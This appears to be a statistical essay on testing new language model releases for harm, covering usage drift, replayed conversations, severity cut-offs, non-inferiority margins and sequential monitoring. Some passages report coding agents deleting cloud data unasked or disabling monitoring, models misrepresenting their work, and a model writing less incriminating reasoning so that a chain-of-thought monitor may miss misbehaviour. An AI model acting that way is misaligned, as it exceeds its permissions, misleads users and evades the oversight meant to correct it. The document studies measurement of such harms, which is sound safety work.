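OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, as Pinterest does, but still consider separate tests for such failures necessary. Heavier sampling also wouldn't reveal a failure that no old conversation gives the new model an opportunity to make.

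The method also doesn't measure how bad each failure is, because the graders answer only yes or no for each category. Separate categories recover some of that information, because a developer can treat sexual content involving minors as more serious than a model claiming to have visited Paris. But within a category, the failure rate could still fall while the harm rose, as happens from version A to version B.

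### Changes while the model stays the same

In the same paper, the researchers measured how much each category's rate varied from week to week within a release and how much it changed from one release to the next. In the median category, the variation within a release was larger. The changes between releases were larger only above the 75th percentile.

Drift of this size can mislead a before-and-after comparison, and collecting more conversations doesn't help. Suppose that a shift in what people ask about raises version A's harm rate from 2.00% in one month to 2.20% in the next. With a million conversations from each month, comparing version A with itself gives a z of almost 10. A developer who had released a new version between the two months would wrongly attribute the 10% increase to the new version. A usage shift in the other direction could just as easily hide a real increase of 5%,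 like version C's.

An A/B test avoids this problem because such shifts affect both versions alike. This is the strongest practical reason to prefer simultaneous random assignment, particularly for small changes. A before-and-after comparison can still reveal large changes. For instance, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and ordinary drift is a less convincing explanation for a threefold rise.

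I would not read the median result as a clean measure of how much usage drifts, though, and neither do the researchers.

OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during each release, so part of the variation came from changes to the product. Chance also causes variation in rare categories. If OpenAI's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations were spread evenly over four weeks, a category with 10 cases per 100,000 would have about five cases a week, and it would not be unusual to see three one week and seven the next. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because its data cover too short a period.

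Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued over several months, and signs of vulnerability among users rose too. People may have become more willing to confide in the model, or different people may have started rating conversations. The researchers conclude that they can't attribute the rise to any single cause, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't have changed that.

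Sometimes even the old version doesn't stay fixed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that routing errors in August 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although the version that customers saw didn't change. Random assignment protects against such a fault only if the fault affects both groups equally. If the fault affects only one group, the test will count its effect as a difference between the models.

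Replaying the same conversations with both models also removes drift in usage and exposes no users to the new version, but it covers only the next answer. Sharma and colleagues found that in most groups of conversations with potential to distort beliefs, the problem escalated as the user built on each confirmation. In a preliminary test, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's forecasts, but the graders labelled only the last answer. Harms that build up over a long conversation are therefore hard to measure without live users.

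### Severity levels in OpenAI's later releases

For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the simulated rates of disallowed content. Because both rates came from replays, errors in the replay software should partly cancel. OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with disallowed sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and disallowed answers on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It called a change significant if p was below 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories, so up to one category in ten could pass by chance even if the models were identical. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

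OpenAI graded misbehaviour by coding agents used inside the company on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. When both models continued the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and observed no level 4 actions, which must be part of a broader misaligned plan.

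The same replays of ChatGPT conversations predicted about 30% fewer cases of the model misrepresenting its work. A fall in this common, mostly mild problem alongside a rise in severe ones resembles version B. But the two results come from different users doing different tasks, so they don't show that severe harm rose while milder harm fell within one population.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a change in the other direction. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 judged misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. If Astra was monitored the same way, some of the drop could be due to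 misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Missed cases are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests.

### Published rates of severe harm

Few developers publish how often severe harm occurs in ordinary use. The safety scores in system cards mostly come from prompts chosen to be difficult, and OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some figures from real use. Sharma and colleagues give some for Claude, and the deployment-simulation paper gives some for GPT-5.4.

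| Product and date | What the rate counts | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 10 messages |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 50 messages |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 30 messages |
| Claude, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 76 conversations |
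| Claude, December 2025 | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 48 conversations |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Answers reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 answers |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 answers |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Disallowed sexual content involving minors | 12.3 answers |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Help with violent crime | 15.9 answers |

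The first three rows describe users rather than failures of the model, since a message with signs of suicidal thoughts may get an excellent answer. The rates also depend on whether users or messages are counted. Of ChatGPT's weekly users, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is three times the share of messages in the second row, even though the definition for messages was broader.

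The figures for Claude and GPT-5.4 also measure different things, so the roughly 15-fold difference between them does not mean that Claude distorts beliefs 15 times as often. One figure counts whole conversations and the other single answers, and the Claude category includes fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions. Figures from one company can be just as hard to compare. The GPT-5.6 system card puts disallowed mental-health answers at 30 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, about six times the figure for GPT-5.4 in the table. Its estimate for harassment is 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 63.4 for GPT-5.4. Changes in definitions, graders or the replay method could explain much of these differences.

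Grading severity adds more uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their grader's ratings fell within one level of a person's rating on the four-level scale. That is good enough for a broad picture, but a one-level error between moderate and severe changes the number of severe cases. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, even clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

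In that work, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65% for mental-health conversations and by about 80% for emotional reliance. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of unsatisfactory answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Reductions this large are unlikely to be mere drift, but the company gives no absolute failure rates for real use and doesn't say whether the remaining failures were mild or severe.

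### No published test of trimming on harm

None of these publications applies a trimmed mean, a capped severity score or a quantile treatment effect to harm, and no other published comparison of deployed models appears to either. The closest work on trimming, such as the simulations by Charette and Boudreault, is about customer behaviour. Abhishek and colleagues come closest on severe tails, but they use a fixed set of prompts. Companies may well use such estimators internally, but there is no public evidence of how they perform on harm.

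One likely reason is that the published comparisons use yes/no labels or count cases at a given severity level, so they have no heavy-tailed scores to trim before averaging. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an average of numerical severity scores.

The cases for and against trimming harm scores both rest on mathematics, simulations and data about other outcomes. Nobody has publicly shown that a trimmed mean revealed a small rise in a deployed model's harm that the ordinary average missed, or that it hid a rise in severe failures. OpenAI has already graded two models' actions from 0 to 4 on the same tasks, and Sharma and colleagues have published the prompts they used to rate conversations from none to severe. A developer could apply either scale to an A/B test and check whether the trimmed and untrimmed results agree.

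## Testing the bulk and the tail separately

A developer with severity scores can keep the precision of a capped mean and still catch a rise in severe failures by testing the two separately. The capped mean leaves out only the average excess over the cut-off c. That excess is itself a product, the share of conversations above c times the average amount by which they exceed it:

E[max(X − c, 0)] = P(X > c) · E[X − c | X > c]

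A million conversations determine the capped mean very precisely and the share above c fairly well, but they often reveal little about how far the worst cases go. That suggests the following procedure:

1. Fix c as a level of severity, with written examples, before collecting any data. A percentile of each version's own scores won't do, because the same share of conversations would then lie above c under both versions, however many severe failures the new one had.
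2. Compare the capped means, and pass the new version only if its increase is below a stated margin.
3. Have people read every conversation that scores above c, without knowing which version produced it, and remove the grader's false alarms.
4. Compare the numbers of confirmed severe failures, again against a stated margin.
5. Report how severe those failures were, with a fitted tail if there are hundreds of them on a fine scale, and otherwise as a plain list.
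6. Release the new version only if it passes both tests.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue for a similar separation, but for different reasons. They count a failure as a cost if someone can defensibly price it, such as a refund issued in error. For harms that people can only rank by severity, they set a maximum tolerated probability for each kind, and no amount of usefulness can compensate for exceeding it. This is an accounting framework rather than an experimental result, but it suits harm well because a single average lets a fall in minor harms offset a rise in severe ones.

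### Margins of acceptable increase

An ordinary test blocks a release only if the new version is significantly worse, so the less data a developer collects, the easier it is to pass. A non-inferiority test, which is common in drug trials, is harder to pass with less data. The developer states the largest increase in harm it would accept, and the new version passes only if the upper confidence limit of the increase is below that margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains that Spotify uses such tests for measures that a product change must not damage.

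The developer has to divide the risk of wrongly blocking a harmless version between the two tests, but not the risk of releasing a harmful one. A version that exceeds one of the margins can be released only if the test for that margin wrongly passes it, which happens at most 2.5% of the time at the usual level. The other test can only make release less likely, so the developer can run both at the full 2.5%. A harmless version, however, can fail either test by chance. To give it an 80% chance of release, the developer divides the 20% risk of a wrongful block between the tests and designs each for 90% power. This adjustment matters more when there are more tests. With ten independent measures at 80% power each, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time.

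For severe failures, let M be the largest acceptable ratio of the new rate to the old. The logarithm of the ratio of two counts has a standard error of about √(1/X₀ + 1/X₁). If both versions really fail equally often, the number of severe failures needed under each is about

2 · (1.96 + 1.28)² / (log M)² ≈ 21 / (log M)²

| Largest acceptable increase | Severe failures needed per version | Conversations per version at 1 in 10,000 |
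|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,300 | 23 million |
| 20% | 630 | 6.3 million |
| 50% | 128 | 1.3 million |
| 100% | 44 | 440,000 |

### Verdicts on A, B and C

Suppose the developer sets c at 1, so that the capped mean is simply the harm rate. It accepts a rise of up to 0.06 percentage points in the harm rate (3% of version A's 2.00%) and a rise of up to 50% in severe failures. With a million conversations per version and results exactly as expected, the comparisons with A come out as follows:

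| New version | Upper limit for the change in harm rate | Upper limit for the ratio of severe failures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of A | +0.04 points | 1.3 | Release |
| B | −0.05 points | 2.5 | Block, because of severe failures |
| C | +0.14 points | 1.3 | Block, because of minor harms |

The design detects both changes that earlier estimators missed, but it can also fail a version that is no worse than A. An exact copy of A passes both tests only about 70% of the time with a million conversations, and about 84% of the time with 1.3 million.

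The two margins allow very different amounts of harm. A rise of 0.06 points means 600 more minor harms per million conversations. A 50% rise in severe failures means only 50 more of them, but these are equivalent to 50,000 minor harms if one severe failure is as bad as a thousand minor ones. The rule blocks C, which raises mean severity by less than 1%. But in almost a third of tests, it would release a version with 20% more severe failures, which adds about 20 times as much harm as C. These margins reflect what a test of this size can detect, so a developer who finds a 50% margin unacceptable needs to test more conversations rather than change the formula.

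### When severe failures become worse

The count in step 4 does not measure how far each case lies above c. If both versions had 100 severe failures but all of the new version's were worse than any of the old version's, the counts would be equal and the new version would pass.

An analyst can use the severity of failures without assigning weights by ranking them. Each conversation below the threshold gets zero, the mildest severe failure gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on, and the analyst adds up the new version's ranks. Rosenbaum and Silber introduced this "aberrant rank" test for randomised experiments in 2008. In the example with 100 failures each, comparing counts gives a z of zero, while comparing ranks gives a z of 6.1. But if the new version has 200 failures against the old version's 100, and its failures are no more severe on average, the ranks give a z of 5.0 and the counts give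 5.8, because the severities then add only noise.

Heng, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Power for Observational Studies of Aberrant Response*, found the same trade-off when they extended the test to non-randomized studies. Their example is stunted growth in Kenyan children, where being slightly short does no serious damage but being very short does. They compared the two tests by how much hidden bias a result could withstand. The rank test did better in three of their four models. The count test did better when the treatment added a constant amount to outcomes with exponential tails, which makes extreme cases more common without making them more extreme. Since nobody knows the right model in advance, they combine the two tests adaptively. Their numbers don't carry over directly to an A/B test because hidden bias is less of a concern there, but the reason for looking at both results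 still applies.

With the three-valued scores of A and B, all severe failures tie and the rank test reduces to the count. Fitting a tail doesn't help either, and the developer should list the cases. With a finer scale, the developer could use Müller's test or a method that resamples the scores below a threshold and models those above it. Wang and Burke considered such a method for eBay, but resampling took too much computing for the number of computations the company ran each day. A developer comparing a few model versions a year wouldn't have that problem.

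### A failure of 1 in 10 million

Version D is the earlier case that tail models couldn't detect. It behaves like A except for one catastrophe per 10 million conversations. Nine out of ten tests with a million conversations contain no catastrophe, and D passes them as easily as a copy of A would. In the tenth, D typically has 101 severe failures instead of 100 and still passes, so only the people reading the cases could stop its release. A much higher threshold is therefore worth adding, so that a single confirmed case above it halts the release until someone has explained it.

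If no catastrophe occurs during the test, monitoring after release may still reveal the problem. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, D would cause about ten catastrophes a day. It would also cause about 10,000 ordinary severe failures a day, so the catastrophes would raise the total by only 0.1%. Catastrophes therefore need their own count and limit, like the tolerated probabilities that Abbas and colleagues propose. If the limit were 1 in 100 million conversations, a version that met it would cause at most one catastrophe a day on average, and the chance of ten or more in a day would be at most about one in 10 million.

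Keeping 1% of users on the old version for comparison wouldn't help much, because even if both versions were equally dangerous, all ten catastrophes would occur under the new one about 90% of the time. With half the users on each version, D would cause about five catastrophes a day and A none. Lindon and Malek's sequential count test would raise an alarm at the eighth catastrophe, in less than two days, with half as many users exposed to D.

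All of this assumes that the grader recognises a catastrophe. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm while a model is still answering or a conversation is still going on. Monitors using a detector trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, but those using a general safety classifier on another dataset caught fewer than 80%, whatever statistical rule turned the scores into alarms.

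The alarm settings may also stop working when the model changes. In an experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), replacing one small language model with a smaller one raised a system's miss rate to 16.4%, against a target of 10%, when the settings still came from the old model. With settings based on fresh data from the new model, the miss rate was 9.9%. A model can also become more harmful without an update. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in prompts, users, tools and retrieved documents as reasons to keep testing after release.

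### Checking the results every day

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix engineers raised too many false alarms by repeatedly running ordinary tests while trying out new software on a small group of users. Waiting for the planned end of the test would have avoided the false alarms but left those users with faulty software for longer.

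One test puts a confidence band around each version's whole distribution, and the bands remain valid however often someone looks at the results. The test raises an alarm once the bands stop overlapping at any point. It ends with an all-clear once the bands rule out any difference larger than a tolerance set in advance. It compares whole distributions because an average can hide serious problems, such as long delays before a video starts in LinkedIn's example. In one case the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, and in another it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. The previous method would have taken half an hour or more.

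These bands are much too wide for comparing harm. They have the same width everywhere in the distribution, although a severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000 involves only a tiny part of it. By their formula, separating A from C would take about 34 million conversations per version, and separating A from B would take about 3.5 billion. The sequential count of severe failures separates A from B after about 300,000. So the developer should monitor the count, and use the bands for outcomes such as response times, where many users are affected.

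A sensible approach is to use the sequential test only to stop early when harm rises, and to run the two margin tests once, at the planned end. Schultzberg and colleagues use the same combination in their simulations. Early alarms can also block a harmless version. If the developer allows this 5% of the time and still wants 80% power overall, each margin test needs a power of 1 − (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.95 × 2), or about 92%. For the margins used here, that takes about 1.4 million conversations per version instead of 1.3 million.

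Spotify's rule also blocks a release if the versions receive the wrong shares of users, which is often a sign of lost data. Lindon and Malek mention an experiment that accidentally dropped users from the treatment group, with a probability that depended on their outcomes. If a logging fault lost the worst conversations under the new version, both margin tests would be biased in that version's favour.

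### Strong effects on a few users

A new version may leave most users unaffected and do great harm to a few. Statisticians have rank tests for this situation, which could be applied to the total harm per user. The standard rank test, Wilcoxon's, orders all outcomes from lowest to highest and compares the ranks in the two groups, and it works best when everyone's outcome shifts by about the same amount. In 1988, Conover and Salsburg worked out the most powerful rank test against small departures from "no effect" when only a fraction of people respond. According to *Inference with interference between units in an fMRI experiment of motor inhibition* (2011), it gives greater emphasis to large responses, and its ranks are almost the same as a set proposed by Stephenson in 1981. Stephenson's score for the outcome with rank r is

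C(r − 1, s − 1)

Each person's score is the number of groups of s people in which that person has the highest outcome. The scores of the people who had the new version therefore add up to the number of groups in which the worst-affected person had the new version. With s = 2 the test is almost identical to Wilcoxon's, and a larger s puts more weight on the highest outcomes.

Rosenbaum's *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007) uses the similarity between the two sets of ranks to estimate the size of uncommon but dramatic effects. Its examples are smoking and birth weight, and DNA damage in aluminium workers. The approach is attractive for studying harm because the test can detect large increases for some people even when the estimated average effect is a decrease, as *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) points out.

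The choice of s matters a great deal, though, and *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) notes that the analyst has to fix it in advance. Suppose each conversation with A or B comes from a different user, and tied scores get their average rank. With s = 30, a seemingly strong emphasis on extremes, a severe failure counts as only about 1.3 minor harms, so B looks safer than A. B looks worse only when s exceeds about 235. Using ranks avoids severity scores, but s still acts as a severity weight, and one that is harder to interpret. Ranking only the cases above c, as in the aberrant rank test, at least keeps minor harms from outweighing severe ones.

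### Many candidate versions

Developers often have several candidates and a limited number of users to test them on. In *A/B Testing* (2018), later published as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues ask whether a company should then run a few large experiments or many small ones. In their model, each innovation has an unknown true value, an experiment with n users measures it with normally distributed noise of variance σ²/n, and the company adopts the innovations that look worthwhile.

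How many users a company should put in each experiment depends on how the true values of its ideas are distributed. If very large values are rare enough, a tiny experiment hardly ever changes the decision, and the company should concentrate its users in a few big experiments. If the tail is so fat that the third moment is infinite (a tail index of 3 or below), most of the total value comes from a few innovations so good that even a small experiment reveals them, and the company should test as many ideas as it can. Researchers estimated a tail index between 1 and 2 from about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, and concluded that Bing's experiments, with about 20 million users each, were larger than necessary.

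This doesn't justify small tests for severe harm. The fat tail in their model is across experiments, meaning that a few innovations have much larger effects than the rest. They assume normal noise within each experiment, which is reasonable for Bing's averages over millions of users. A heavy tail of harm occurs within a single experiment, where a few conversations dominate the average, and it makes small tests less informative.

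Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates on 50,000 conversations each, a million in total, and the old version on another 50,000. These samples are large enough to detect a 12% rise in the harm rate with 80% power. But a candidate like A would have about five severe failures and one like B about ten, a difference the test would usually miss. Even if all 20 candidates were as dangerous as A, the one with the fewest severe failures would typically have only one severe failure. Small tests are useful for discarding candidates that are clearly bad or no better than the old version. The best remaining candidate then needs the full two-part test on new conversations.

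### The choice of cut-off and margins

Whoever sets the cut-off c can influence the result, and the main danger is setting it too low. If the developer set c at 0.5, every minor harm would count as a severe failure. B would then have 19,105 severe failures against A's 20,000, and it would pass both tests. A cut-off that is too high hurts the developer more than users. If no conversation exceeds it, there are no failures to compare, and the new version can't pass a test based on a ratio. Capping the bulk at 100 would also bring back so much noise that even a copy of A would usually fail.

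The developer can limit this freedom by publishing c with examples before the test and keeping it the same across releases. The developer can also count failures above several thresholds and require the new version to pass at each one. By Schultzberg and colleagues' argument, this doesn't raise the chance of wrongly releasing a version, although it does raise the chance of wrongly blocking one.

Severity weights matter less here than in a comparison of means, because neither test uses the judgment that a severe failure is a thousand times as bad as a minor harm. Comparing A and C requires no weights, because A does at least as well at every level of severity. Lindon and colleagues cite the general result that such a version has the lower expected loss under any scale on which worse outcomes never count for less. A and B can't be ordered this way. Someone who thinks a severe failure is only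 five times as bad as a minor harm would regard B as an improvement, but the rule would still block it. The developer makes a value judgment when it decides that fewer minor harms can't compensate for more severe failures.

Using two tests reduces power. Raising the power of the severe-failure test from 80% to 90% takes about a third more conversations. That seems a modest increase for catching both B and C, though the developer could instead accept more wrongful blocks. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the conventional 5% significance threshold far from optimal for Amazon's supply chain decisions because it favoured the status quo over useful changes. There is a better reason to favour the status quo when a change could cause severe harm.

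The margin also prevents a common misreading of small tests. With 20,000 conversations per version, a developer who saw two severe failures under A and four under B could report that it found no significant increase. B fails under the margin rule, however, because the data are compatible with a ratio far above 1.5. If neither version has any severe failures, the developer needs an absolute margin instead, such as five additional failures per million conversations, and has to justify the number of people those failures would harm at full scale.

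Increases within the margin can also compound over successive releases. If each new version may have a severe failure rate up to 50% higher than the one before, five releases could raise the rate by a factor of 7.6 while each stays within the margin. The developer should therefore compare each version's rate with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor's rate.
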